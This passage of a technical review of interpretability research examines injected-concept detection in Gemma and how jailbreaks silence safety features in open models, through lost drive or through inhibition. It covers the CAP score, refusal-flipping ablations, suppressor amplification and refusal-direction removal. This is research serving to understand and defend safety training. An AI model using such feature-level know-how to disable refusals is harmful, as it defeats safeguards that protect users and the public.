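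In principle, a researcher could use this to find the heads that connect the weapon with the request in the plain prompt, then check the same heads in the jailbreak. Large negative terms would suggest inhibition. If the usual positive terms were absent, that would suggest missing input. Kamath and colleagues' case studies cover repeated names, antonyms, multiple-choice questions and true or false statements, but not this jailbreak.

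Like an ordinary attribution graph, the formula misses inactive features. If either feature in a pair has an activation of zero, the pair's term is zero, so a list of the largest terms won't include the pair that should have drawn attention to the request. The researcher would first have to find that pair on the plain request.

The breakdown also explains attention scores rather than the final shares of attention, which depend on the scores at other positions too. For example, two positions with scores of 3 and 0 get 95% and 5% of the attention. If the second score rises to 6, the first position's share falls to 5% even though its score hasn't changed. The method gives the scores at every position, including their negative terms, but Kamath and colleagues say that finding the important inhibitory effects still requires manual inspection.

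Later work did trace an attention failure in Haiku. In the November edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. It answered all of them correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement that the user intended harm. In 93% of cases, a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. But the attention heads that normally select the correct answer often attended to the wrong one.

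Goel and colleagues found that a refusal feature at the query position interacted negatively with features for harmful content at the key positions, which lowered the attention scores on the correct answer. Steering against only the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Weakening the main harm feature on the correct answer did not reliably restore accuracy, and they suspect that the model's assessment of harm is spread over more features and layers.

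This result shows that attention tracing can explain why a head failed to attend to something. But that failure came from inhibition between active features, and the researchers could compare the prompts with the same questions without the harmful statement. In the jailbreak, the cause is more likely a missing positive interaction, which is harder to find.

Newer tools make such a search easier. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe an interface that can break down the score for any chosen pair of positions, including pairs the head paid little attention to. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced public graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model to use fewer interactions, so there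 are fewer to inspect. In its version of GPT-2, explaining 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original.

None of these tools automatically identifies the connection that should have formed. Luger and colleagues studied one query and one key at a time, and they note that this approach would miss any behaviour that depends on competition between keys.

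## A default "No" that must be switched off: detecting injected concepts

In both Haiku cases, the researchers worked out what was missing by comparing the prompt with a differently worded one. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues make a closer comparison using Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. They use the same text in every run and vary only whether they add a vector to the model's internal activity. They found that when the model reports the vector, it answers "Yes" largely because features that promote "No" become less active.

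### Asking a model about an injected thought

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the task in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). In the prompt, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activity and will do so on half of the trials. Lindsey then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

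To make a vector for "bread", Macar and colleagues record the residual stream at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtract its average over 100 unrelated words. They multiply the result by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream at layer 37. A strength of 4 worked best. Another language model then judges whether each response claims to have noticed something.

The *detection rate* is the share of trials with an injection on which the model claims to notice one. The *false positive rate* is the share of trials without an injection on which it makes the same claim. Both are needed because a model that always answered "Yes" would score 100% on each. Across 500 concepts, Gemma's false positive rate was zero and its detection rate averaged 38%, ranging from 0% for silk to 100% for garlic. The false positive rate depends on details of the prompt, which numbers each trial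 from 1 to 10. With "Trial 30" instead, the model reliably reported a thought about apples that nobody had injected.

A model's ability to name the injected concept is unsurprising, because adding a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely. Lindsey finds it more interesting that the model notices an injection at all. Hundreds of different vectors have to lead to the same answer, "Yes", and none has an obvious connection to that word.

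### The features that promote "No"

Macar and colleagues first looked for the layers that matter for detection. In runs with an injection, they replaced each later MLP layer's output with its average from runs without one. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. They then used public transcoders for layers 38 to 61 to examine individual features, measuring their activity at the last token before the response.

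They scored each feature by its direct effect on the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No":

direct effect = *a* × (*d* · (*u*(Yes) − *u*(No))),

where *a* is the feature's activation, *d* is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and *u*(Yes) and *u*(No) are the directions from which the model calculates the two logits. A negative score means that the feature favours "No". The researchers took the 200 features with the most negative scores and called them *gate* features.

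Like an attribution graph, this score misses inactive features, because they score zero. The researchers report how many concepts each gate was active on, which suggests that they calculated the scores from runs with an injection. If so, they would have missed any gate that every injection turned off completely.

The highest-ranked gate is feature 9959 in layer 45. In ordinary text, it fires just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". It is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection strength increases, whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it. A plot of its activation against strength is therefore an upside-down V with its peak at zero. Gates like this one form a default pathway, much as the "can't answer" features do in Haiku.

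### The features that push the gates down

A gate can't produce this inverted V if its only input is the injected vector directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its activation is 12 without an injection and its weight on the vector is −2. An injection at strength 4 lowers the activation to 4, but one at strength −4 raises it to 20. For the activation to fall in both cases, the gate needs input from earlier features that each respond to one direction. If one feature gains 2 per unit of positive strength, another gains 2 per unit of negative strength, and both have a weight of −1 to the gate, the activation falls to 4 in both cases.

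Macar and colleagues call these earlier features *evidence carriers*. They selected features that met four conditions:

1. The feature becomes more active as the injection gets stronger.
2. Its activity has some correlation with the detection rate.
3. Its activity has some correlation with how often the model names the concept when the researchers start its response with "Yes".
4. It has a negative weight to the top gates, meaning that the direction it writes opposes the direction they read.

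Evidence carriers are therefore suppressors in the sense used here, although Macar and colleagues use the word "suppressor" for features that support a gate. The carriers are most common in layer 38, just after the injection, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61. Some carriers are specific to a concept, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others, including several that normally fire on interjections in informal text, respond to many concepts.

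The second and third conditions are loose because they accept any nonzero correlation. About 441,000 features qualified, or 7% of those in the layers searched. Membership in this group is weak evidence of what any single feature does.

### Testing both stages

Ablation often means setting a feature to zero, but Macar and colleagues use it to mean resetting a feature to its value in a run without an injection. This matters for gates, which are less active when there is an injection. Resetting a gate makes it more active, whereas setting it to zero would remove whatever push towards "No" it still had. The researchers also did the reverse, called patching, by running the model without an injection but giving features their values from an injected run.

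| Features changed | Detection when reset in injected runs | Detection when patched into runs without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 gates | Falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | Reaches 25.1% at most |
| Up to 441,000 evidence carriers | Falls from 38.6% to 13.8% | Reaches about 10.5% |
| The 200 features that most promote "Yes" | No meaningful change | Stays near zero |

The researchers chose the gates because they promote "No", so making them more active was always likely to reduce detection. The more informative result is that returning them to their ordinary level removed three-quarters of it. In patching, lowering the gates can produce a "Yes" without any injection, but less often than an injection does, so the gates are not the whole mechanism. The gates also seem to affect whether the model reports the concept more than whether it can identify it. With the gates reset and the response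 started with "Yes", the model still named the concept 46.2% of the time, down from 57.7%.

To test the connection between the two stages, the researchers reset the carriers and measured the top gate. At a strength of 4, the gate's activation roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. Two other gates behaved similarly. The strongest 5% of the carriers, still thousands of features, were enough to raise the top gate's activation substantially. No small group of carriers was necessary or sufficient for detection.

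The test had similar results for trees, which the model detected 97% of the time, and for monuments, which it never detected. Macar and colleagues suggest that the model misses a concept when the carriers don't push the gates down far enough. The top gate tends to be more active for concepts that the model misses, but the correlation is only −0.23, which would account for about 5% of the variation in detection. Differences between concepts must depend mostly on something else, possibly including the other gates.

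### What a graph of the "Yes" answer would show

With the injection present, the top gate falls, but only to about 1,700–2,300 for the six concepts tested. An ordinary attribution graph of the injected run could therefore include it, along with negative arrows from any carriers that survived pruning. Other gates may fall to zero for some concepts and would then have no node.

Even if the graph included the gate, a reader could easily misread its role. The gate's arrow to the output favours "No", so it would look like an obstacle that the model overcame. The features with positive arrows to "Yes" would look like the reason for the answer, even though they had no meaningful effect when Macar and colleagues reset or patched them.

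The invented numbers below show how this can happen. Each row gives a contribution to the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit, so the model prefers "Yes" when the total is positive.

| Source | Without injection | With injection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | −6 | −2 | +4 |
| Features that promote "Yes" | +2 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Everything else | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | −3 | +1.5 | +4.5 |

A graph of the injected run contains only the middle column, where the features that promote "Yes" make the largest positive contribution. The last column shows that these features barely changed and that the gate accounts for 4 of the 4.5 points that turned "No" into "Yes". Resetting the gate would lower the total to −2.5 and restore the "No". Resetting the "Yes" features would only lower it to +1, so the answer would still be "Yes".

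In the real experiment, the injection activates some of the features that promote "Yes". Several fire on surprised or emphatic expressions in informal text, as some carriers do. Macar and colleagues conclude that these features respond to the injection without driving the decision. But their test removes only the activation that the injection added, so it does not show what would happen if these features were set to zero. They might support "Yes" equally in both runs, which would help explain the level of the logit but not why the answer changed.

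### Attributing the change from a reference run

Macar and colleagues developed a method called *steering attribution* that explains the last column of such a table. It treats the injection strength, *s*, as a dial and divides its total effect on the output among the features. If *L* is the output of interest, such as the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit, each feature's share at a given strength is a product of two rates:

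steering attribution = (∂*L*/∂*A*) × (∂*A*/∂*s*).

The first term is how fast the output changes with the feature's activation, *A*. The second is how fast the activation changes with the injection strength. A feature scores highly only if it both responds to the injection and affects the answer.

For a gate, both terms are negative, because more gate activity makes "Yes" less likely and more injection makes the gate less active. Their product is positive, so the method counts the drop in the gate's activity as a reason for the "Yes". Arrows work in the same way, so a carrier that becomes more active and favours "Yes" by making a gate less active gets a positive arrow to that gate, even though its weight to the gate is negative.

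These rates change as the injection gets stronger, so the researchers add them up from zero to the full strength and divide by the total change in the output, Δ*L*:

node importance = (1/Δ*L*) × ∫ (∂*L*/∂*A*) × (∂*A*/∂*s*) d*s*.

In the example, suppose the gate falls from 12 to 4 and each unit of its activation lowers the output by 0.5. Its importance is −0.5 × (4 − 12) ÷ 4.5, or 0.89. The importances add up to 1 over any set of features and error terms that captures all of the injection's influence exactly once, such as those for the residual stream at one layer.

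Adding up the whole path also captures the contribution of a feature that ends at zero. Suppose the gate reaches zero halfway to full strength. At full strength it no longer responds to small changes in the injection, so a measurement taken only there would assign it zero attribution. The sum includes the first half of the path, where the gate was falling. It can still underestimate the fall if the feature follows the JumpReLU rule, because a rate of change does not capture the sudden drop from the threshold to zero.

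The run without an injection serves as the reference. It has the same tokens in the same positions, so differences in wording can't explain any of the change, as they could between the questions about Jordan and Batkin. Attribution between two different inputs has to account for those differences separately. Steering attribution also follows the injection's effects through attention, which ordinary attribution graphs hold fixed.

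The method also doesn't require guessing which features to add. The computation needed for node importance depends on the number of strengths measured, not the number of features. Arrows take more computation, so the researchers calculate them only between the most important nodes. In their graph for "bread", feature 9959 is a prominent node that receives input from both food-related and more general features. When they added up importance by layer, layer 45 was the most important MLP layer, which agrees with the earlier test that replaced whole layers.

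The method explains only what changed between the two runs, so the choice of reference run affects the result. Macar and colleagues trained a fixed vector that raised detection by 75 percentage points when they added it at layer 29 in every run. In graphs made with this vector, the top gate was much less important, and features in the last few layers mattered more. The researchers think the vector bypasses the gates. The gate's lower importance may also be partly because the vector already lowers the gates in the reference run, leaving them less room to fall. A feature held at zero in both runs, and at every strength between them, would have zero importance.

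### Where the default comes from

Macar and colleagues compared the chat version of Gemma with the base model and with a copy of the chat version with its refusal direction removed. This direction is the difference between the model's average activity on harmful and harmless instructions, and removing it makes the model refuse less.

| Version of Gemma3-27B | Detection rate | False positive rate | Inverted V in the top gate |
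|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40–42% | 42% | Much weaker |
| Chat | 11% | 0% | Clear |
| Chat, refusal direction removed | 64% | 7% | Clear |

The figures for the two chat models use a strength of 2, because removing the refusal direction made responses less coherent at higher strengths. The base model's figures cover strengths up to 4.

The base model claims to notice a thought about as often without an injection as with one, so its answers don't indicate whether a concept was injected. It appears to lack the default "No". Removing the refusal direction greatly raises detection but leaves the gates' response intact, which suggests that refusal training adds a separate pressure to deny having thoughts. The researchers used the chat model's transcoders for all three versions, so a gate may look weaker in the base model partly because those transcoders' features describe that model less well.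 But replacing whole layers, which does not depend on the transcoders, also had no clear effect at layer 45 in the base model.

OLMo-3.1-32B is an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of training, so researchers could use it to narrow down when the ability appears. After training on example responses, its false positive rate was still higher than its detection rate. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to favour the better of two responses. After that stage, the false positive rate fell to about zero and the model detected some injections. When the researchers repeated this stage but picked the preferred response at random, the benefit almost disappeared. They did not find out how preference training produces the gates.

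Base models can nevertheless report some injections when the question doesn't allow a "No". In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a base OLMo model's activity on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. It was right 89.6% of the time when the injection was at the first layer and 37.7% when it was at layer 6, compared with 11.1% by chance. The task is too different to contradict the results on Gemma, but the results suggest that preference training may add the default "No" more than the underlying sensitivity.

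A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters also shows evidence of a default denial. According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), the model's output denies that a concept was injected even though its internal activity contains a clear detection signal, which weakens in the final layers. Adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% and false positives by only 0.6%.

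### What switches the gates off

The gates may not be specific to questions about injected thoughts. The top gate fires before "no" in ordinary text. *Introspection or entropy?* reports that injecting a concept into open models also raises the "Yes" logit on unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. An injection might simply disrupt a general tendency to answer "No".

Macar and colleagues argue against a simple bias towards "Yes". If a single direction decided the answer, a vector and its opposite could not both lead to detection. For pairs of concepts that the model detected well, the difference between their vectors and the opposite of that difference both led to detection 23.3% of the time. This result rules out a single direction as the full explanation, but the model could still have a general "No" pathway that many kinds of disturbance can weaken. Measuring the same gates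 while the model answers the question about the Earth would test that possibility more directly.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a related doubt in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues therefore suspect that models detect anything unusual, not specifically a change to their internal activity. If so, the ability may not deserve to be called introspection. The doubt has less bearing on the two-stage circuit, since carriers that respond to anything unusual could still lower the gates.

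The details of the circuit come mainly from Gemma3-27B, because it is one of the few large models with public transcoders. The behaviour may not be universal, as the title of *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* indicates. Transcoder features may also differ from the units the model uses. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoided that problem by studying attention heads in three smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They injected a concept at one of ten positions and asked the model to name the position or answer "none".

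Zou and colleagues searched the middle layers for groups of 32 heads that control whether the model reports a position at all. When they reset these heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often, even when other heads that help choose the position kept the information from the injected run. Macar and colleagues found that no single head was critical in Gemma3-27B and that replacing whole attention layers had little effect. The two studies used different tasks and models, and Zou and colleagues selected their heads jointly, which can reveal a group whose members compensate for one another. Both studies found that components can switch the report off while information about the injection remains elsewhere in the model, but their results differ on whether attention heads or MLP features do most of the switching.

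## Safety features held down during jailbreaks: a score for suppression

The Haiku jailbreak seems to have worked because the refusal features lacked input. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta argue that other jailbreaks work by inhibition. On their account, the harmful request still pushes safety features to fire, but features that respond to the new wording hold them down. Swain and Dutta propose a score for finding the suppressed safety features, so that researchers don't have to guess which ones are missing.

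The study covers five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Gemma-3-4B-IT, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B are trained to follow instructions, while Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B are base models that only continue text. The features come from per-layer transcoders, in which each feature writes only to its own layer's output.

### How the score works

The score, Counterfactual Activation Potential (CAP), multiplies three quantities. *Encoder alignment* is meant to capture how strongly a prompt drives a feature:

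α = *e* · *r*,

where *e* is the set of weights with which the feature reads the residual stream, and *r* is the residual stream averaged over the prompt's tokens.

*Suppression strength* adds up the inhibition from active features:

γ = the sum of |*w*(*s*→*f*)| × *a*(*s*) over all suppressors *s*,

where *a*(*s*) is a suppressor's average activation on the prompt and *w*(*s*→*f*) is its negative weight to the feature. This weight covers only the direct route through the residual stream, so γ leaves out inhibition that arrives through attention.

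A feature's *safety criticality* (SC) is the share of refused prompts that the model complies with once the researchers set the feature to zero. They test only prompts on which the feature was active.

Swain and Dutta average α and γ over all the prompts that the model refused, including those on which the feature was silent. They then express each average as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean for all features with an SC above zero. The score is

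CAP = *z*(α) × *z*(γ) × SC.

Suppose a feature has an alignment α of 16 and two suppressors. One has a weight of −0.5 and an activation of 10, and the other has a weight of −2 and an activation of 2, so the feature's suppression γ is 0.5 × 10 + 2 × 2 = 9. If alignment has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, *z*(α) is 1.5. If suppression has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, *z*(γ) is also 1.5. If ablating the feature turns 40 of 100 refusals into compliance, its CAP is 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.9.

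### Searching for candidates

Measuring SC takes about 12 minutes per feature on a fast GPU. The transcoders for Qwen3-8B have 5.9 million features, so testing them all would take one GPU about 135 years. Swain and Dutta therefore choose 50 candidates in a first stage that takes less compute.

They ran each model on 86,157 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public set of harmful and harmless requests, and had another language model label each response as benign, a refusal or a successful jailbreak. For each prompt they recorded the 100 most active features. The first stage filters these records without running the model again and takes under a minute.

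| Features that remain | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded on at least one prompt | 35,831 | 2,301 |
| Recorded on at least 10 refused prompts | 3,015 | 149 |
| More total activity on refused prompts than on benign ones | 1,670 | 147 |
| At least 1.5 times as much | 1,080 | 107 |
| Top 50 by standardised difference | 50 | 50 |

Total activity is a feature's mean activation when it fires, multiplied by the number of prompts on which it fires. Ranking by frequency alone had selected features that fire on almost everything, and ranking by strength alone, features that fired on only one to three refused prompts. The last step divides the difference in mean activation between refused and benign prompts by the typical variation within each group, which favours consistent differences. The second stage measures SC for the 50 candidates, using up to 100 refused prompts for each.

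This is a contrast pair like the comparison of Batkin with Jordan, but on a larger scale. A feature that never fires on a refused prompt can't become a candidate, even if something suppresses it every time. Recording only the 100 most active features also excludes any feature that inhibition always keeps weak.

The final cut may discard important features too. On Gemma-2-2B, the candidate ranked 41st by standardised difference had an SC of 0.79, close to the highest in the set. On Qwen3-8B, the same cut removed 1,030 of the 1,080 remaining features.

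### Ablating the candidates

Most candidates affected at least one refusal.

| Model | Candidates that flipped at least one refusal | Highest SC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50 of 50 | 0.791 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50 of 50 | 0.733 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 47 of 50 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 of 50 | 0.538 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 39 of 50 | 0.825 |

One flip in up to 100 trials is a lenient threshold, because ablating an unrelated feature might also flip the occasional response. The paper reports no baseline from ablating unrelated features for this test. The highest scores are harder to attribute to chance. Swain and Dutta also repeated the search for three models on a second set of prompts, HarmBench. On Gemma-3-4B-IT, the second search validated 39 features, of which 33 were the same as before, and their SC barely changed.

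The results for base models are harder to interpret because these models rarely refuse outright. Gemma-2-2B typically drifts into unrelated text, which the judge may count as a refusal. In one published example about a phishing website, the responses with and without ablation both describe a company's IT department dealing with an attack. They differ only at the end of the last sentence, yet the example is meant to show a refusal turning into compliance.

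The paper gives the highest SC on Gemma-2-2B as 0.81 in its main search and 0.852 in an earlier set of ablations on ten features. One feature scored 0.824 in the earlier set and 0.65 in the main search, so a difference of 0.1 or more between two features may not be meaningful.

### Comparing refused and jailbroken prompts

For the three instruction-trained models, Swain and Dutta compared prompts the models refused with reworded versions that made the same request and got a harmful answer. They used an existing automated attack to produce the reworded versions, and tracked ten features per model.

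The largest change was in a layer-27 feature of Qwen3-1.7B. Its suppression strength quadrupled and its activation fell by 80%, from 59.6 to 11.9. In Qwen3-8B, suppression of the two features with the highest CAP more than tripled, and their activations fell by 60% and 55%. The top feature tested in Gemma-3-4B-IT lost 33% of its activation as its suppression rose 2.3 times. Across all 30 features, activation nearly always moved in the opposite direction to suppression:

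| | Activation fell | Activation rose |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression rose | 19 | 2 |
| Suppression fell | 1 | 8 |

This is good evidence that inhibition and activation are linked, but it doesn't show how much of each fall the inhibition caused. For example, one Qwen3-8B feature's activation fell from 51.7 to 20.9, a drop of 30.8, while its suppression rose to 3.2 times the original level. The published results don't include that original level. If it was 14, suppression increased by 2.2 × 14 = 30.8, enough to explain the whole drop. If it was 5, suppression increased by 11, and most of the drop had another cause, such as weaker drive.

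The researchers also chose refused prompts on which each feature was most active, so its activation would probably have fallen somewhat after any rewording. Comparing the successful jailbreaks with rewordings that the model still refused would show how much of the drop is specific to successful jailbreaks.

None of these average activations fell to zero. The features mostly resemble the earlier example of partial suppression, so an ordinary attribution graph of the jailbroken prompt could still include them and the inhibitory arrows pointing to them. A feature with a nonzero average can still be inactive at some tokens, but the results don't show that jailbreaks usually remove these features from the graph altogether.

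The pattern does not hold on Gemma-2-2B. Suppression rose by a factor of 3.2 to 6.6 for all ten features tested, but only three became less active on the prompt. Five became more active and two did not change. Swain and Dutta suggest that some of these features act while the model is writing its response, which a measurement on the prompt would miss, and that others respond to the longer, more structured text of the reworded prompts.

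Part of the effect may come from how the score, γ, counts inhibition. Features in superposition overlap slightly, so many pairs have small weights that serve no purpose. In a pre-activation, the positive and negative contributions from these weights partly cancel. But γ adds only the negative ones, so it can rise for almost any feature when a prompt activates more features overall. Measuring γ for features unrelated to safety on the same pairs of prompts would test this.

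Jailbreaks can also succeed without suppressing a critical feature. On Gemma-3-4B-IT, ablating one layer-33 feature flipped 82.5% of refusals, the highest rate the main search found on any model. Yet in successful jailbreaks this feature was 16% more active than when the model refused, and its suppression was slightly lower.

The candidates' location in the model also raises doubt about whether suppressing them causes the model to comply. In Qwen3-8B, 52% of the candidates are in the last layer, where features act directly on the choice of the next token. If a last-layer feature promotes words used in refusals, earlier layers may inhibit it because they have already determined that the model will comply. The suppression would then carry out that decision rather than cause it. Ablating the feature could still flip refusals, because it would remove some of the support for those words.

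### Changing the suppressors directly

To test whether inhibition can cause compliance, Swain and Dutta kept the refused prompts unchanged and multiplied the activations of each feature's suppressors. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen active features in the same layers.

| Intervention | Change in the feature's activation | Refusals flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressors × 2 | −24% | 9% |
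| Suppressors × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random features × 8 | −6% | 5% |

The contrast with random features suggests that the negative weights matter. But the eightfold intervention was well beyond the two- to fourfold increases that the jailbreaks caused in the most affected features, and the fourfold intervention flipped only 18% of refusals.

The activations also fell less than simple arithmetic predicts. If doubling the suppressors removes 24% of a feature's activation, multiplying them by four should remove 72%, and multiplying them by eight should reduce it to zero. The averages may combine some features that reached zero early with others that barely changed, or other parts of the model may compensate.

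A suppressor can also affect refusal through routes that bypass the feature being tested. Swain and Dutta could check this by amplifying the suppressors while holding the safety feature at its original value. If the model still complied as often as it did when the feature was free to change, the compliance would have come from those other routes.

Undoing a jailbreak was much harder. When the researchers reduced the suppressors on jailbroken prompts, the safety features became more active, but the model did not reliably refuse. This partial release supports the claim that inhibition was holding the features down, but not that the inhibition of any single feature decided the outcome.

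In a separate test on Gemma-2-2B, Swain and Dutta set one feature at a time back to its value on the refused prompt. This restored refusal on 27 of 182 jailbroken prompts (14.8%). They infer that refusal depends on several features together, so restoring one usually isn't enough even though losing one can break it. Ablation may also understate a feature's importance if dormant backup features take over.

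The 14.8% is a poor estimate of how often restoring a suppressed feature brings back a refusal, because most of the ten features in this test had not lost activation. For the three that had, restoring the original value brought back refusals on 10%, 20% and 25% of prompts. Another feature averaged zero on both versions of the prompt, so there was nothing to restore, and it never brought back a refusal. The highest rate, 30%, came from a feature whose average activation had risen from 1.3 to 24.3 in the jailbreak, so restoring its original value meant turning it down.

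### What the score misses

Encoder alignment is a feature's pre-activation averaged over the prompt. The residual stream already contains the output of all earlier features, including the suppressors, so this average is the feature's drive minus its inhibition and doesn't measure the two separately.

In the worked example about the athlete, the "can't answer" feature receives +5 of excitation and −9 of inhibition, so its alignment is −4. Swain and Dutta call a feature suppressed when its alignment is positive and its suppressors are active, so their definition would exclude "can't answer". Adding the inhibition back would give a better estimate of the feature's drive, −4 + 9 = 5. This estimate is exact only if the suppression strength captures all the inhibition and both quantities describe the same token.

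The score also can't distinguish a feature with strong drive and strong inhibition from one with little of either, because two negative standardised terms multiply to a positive. In the earlier example, a feature with an alignment of 16 and a suppression strength of 9 scored 0.9. A feature with an alignment of 4 and a suppression strength of 3 is 1.5 standard deviations below average on both. With the same SC, its CAP is −1.5 × −1.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.9.

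The Gemma-3-4B-IT feature that lost 33% of its activation has a CAP of 0.353, even though its alignment and suppression strength are both about 0.7 standard deviations below average. The four features with the highest CAP on that model, including one at 9.796, do not appear in the matched-prompt results. On Qwen3-1.7B, the features ranked second to fourth are also missing. The claim that jailbreaks suppress the highest-CAP features is therefore untested for most of those features on these two models.

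The components may be useful even if their product is flawed. Swain and Dutta trained simple classifiers to distinguish harmful prompts that Gemma-2-2B refused from benign prompts. A classifier using the CAP components of the 50 candidate features scored 0.788, while one using the same features' activations scored 0.657, where 0.5 is chance. Values below the threshold therefore carry information that is lost in the activations. The CAP classifier gave more weight to alignment than to suppression strength, so much of the gain may come simply from reading pre-activations.

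### Are silent features usually suppressed?

A refusal feature can also become less active because it loses its input. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that jailbreaks reduce the activity of specific refusal features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that features for harmful content drive the refusal features. When they turned down the harm features, the suppression rate of the refusal features was 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random features. The probability of starting a response with "I" fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama.

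Yeo and colleagues call this suppression, but in this report's terms the refusal features had lost some of their drive. Their result fits the explanation of the Haiku jailbreak. A single jailbreak could also involve both lost drive and inhibition.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, provide evidence from ordinary text. They recorded the features active on a noun such as "shovel" and then added up to five compatible adjectives, such as "yellow". Typically, between 20% and 60% of the original features became inactive on the noun. If features simply added up, the shovel features would have stayed active and some yellow ones would have joined them.

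To find out why features that had been active in earlier layers went silent, Bolik and colleagues measured their pre-activations where they did so. They called a value "near zero" if it was between −θ and θ, where θ is the feature's own firing threshold, and "negative" if it was below −θ. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% were near zero on the noun and few were negative. They conclude that these features mostly went silent without strong suppression.

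A near-zero total does not rule out inhibition, because inputs of +5 and −5 give the same total as no input. But if the opposing inputs were large and unrelated, they would be unlikely to cancel exactly in 80% of the features. Weak inhibition fits the result better because the near-zero band extends up to the threshold. For example, an inhibitory input of only −0.5 can switch off a feature with a threshold of 2 by lowering it from 2.3 to 1.8. The data are therefore evidence against strong inhibition as the usual cause, but not against weak inhibition of features that were barely active.

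The pattern also varies between models. Larger Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.1 8B broadly resembled the smallest Gemma. In Mistral-7B, almost all the lost features were negative. GPT-2 Small showed no clear pattern, with few features in either category.

Some of this variation may come from the dictionaries. Mistral's dictionary has no learned thresholds, so Bolik and colleagues set θ to 0.1, which may be a much narrower band. For GPT-2 they used a TopK dictionary, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features at each position and sets the rest to zero. A feature with a clearly positive pre-activation can then be inactive because others are higher, which would put it outside both categories.

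Adding an adjective to a noun differs greatly from a jailbreak, so the 80% is not an estimate of how many missing safety features lack drive. It does show that a feature's inactivity alone is weak evidence of suppression.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports ablations in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in individual cells. Among 52,116 sizeable effects on later features, ablating a feature reduced the later feature's activity in 80.1% of cases and increased it in the rest. The paper calls the reductions "inhibitory", but a reduction after ablation means that the ablated feature had been supporting the later one. Only the increases, about a fifth of the effects, are releases from suppression. The proportions may differ in language models.

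### Silence caused by the dictionary

Sometimes a feature is inactive because of how the dictionary represents a concept. In *feature absorption*, a general feature fails to fire on some examples of its concept because a more specific feature already represents it. For example, a feature for words starting with S might not fire on "shovel" if the shovel feature already includes that information. Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption explains most of their lost features, because the losses were similar in dictionaries designed to reduce it.

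*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrates another cause in a small artificial model whose concepts are all known. The model compresses 32 concepts into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. It sometimes saves space by giving two concepts the same direction with opposite signs. The dictionary then learns one feature for the shared direction. Since activations can't be negative, that feature fires for one concept and never for the other.

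In a well-trained dictionary, all 22 concepts had a feature whose direction closely matched, ignoring sign. Two of those features never fired in 500 examples of their matching concept, although the directions were almost identical. In a poorly trained dictionary, this happened for three of the 18 matched concepts. Bal traces all five cases to opposite pairs. The paper's higher figure of 77% comes from an earlier run and mostly counts features whose directions did not meet the paper's own standard for a match.

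Bal also tested 83 concepts in a published dictionary for GPT-2 Small. Only seven had a close enough match, even with a lower standard, and one of those features never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

An opposite pair can look like strong suppression. Suppose one concept contributes +5 to the shared feature and the other contributes −5. When only the second concept is present, the feature's pre-activation is −5, and features that write the second concept have large negative arrows into it. But nothing is driving the feature to fire, so it would stay inactive even without those arrows, and the negative value indicates only that the second concept is present.

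In a TopK dictionary, a feature can also be inactive because other features were stronger. In the poorly trained dictionary, one feature was so close to the cut-off that tiny rounding differences made it active on one computer system and inactive on another. Features in the transcoders described earlier don't compete this way because each has its own threshold.

As an easy first check, Bal recommends running the dictionary on clear examples of a concept and counting how often the supposed feature fires. If a "harmful request" feature is inactive on requests that the model plainly recognises as harmful and refuses, its inactivity during a jailbreak is weak evidence about what the jailbreak did.

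## Comparing graphs from two prompts or two models

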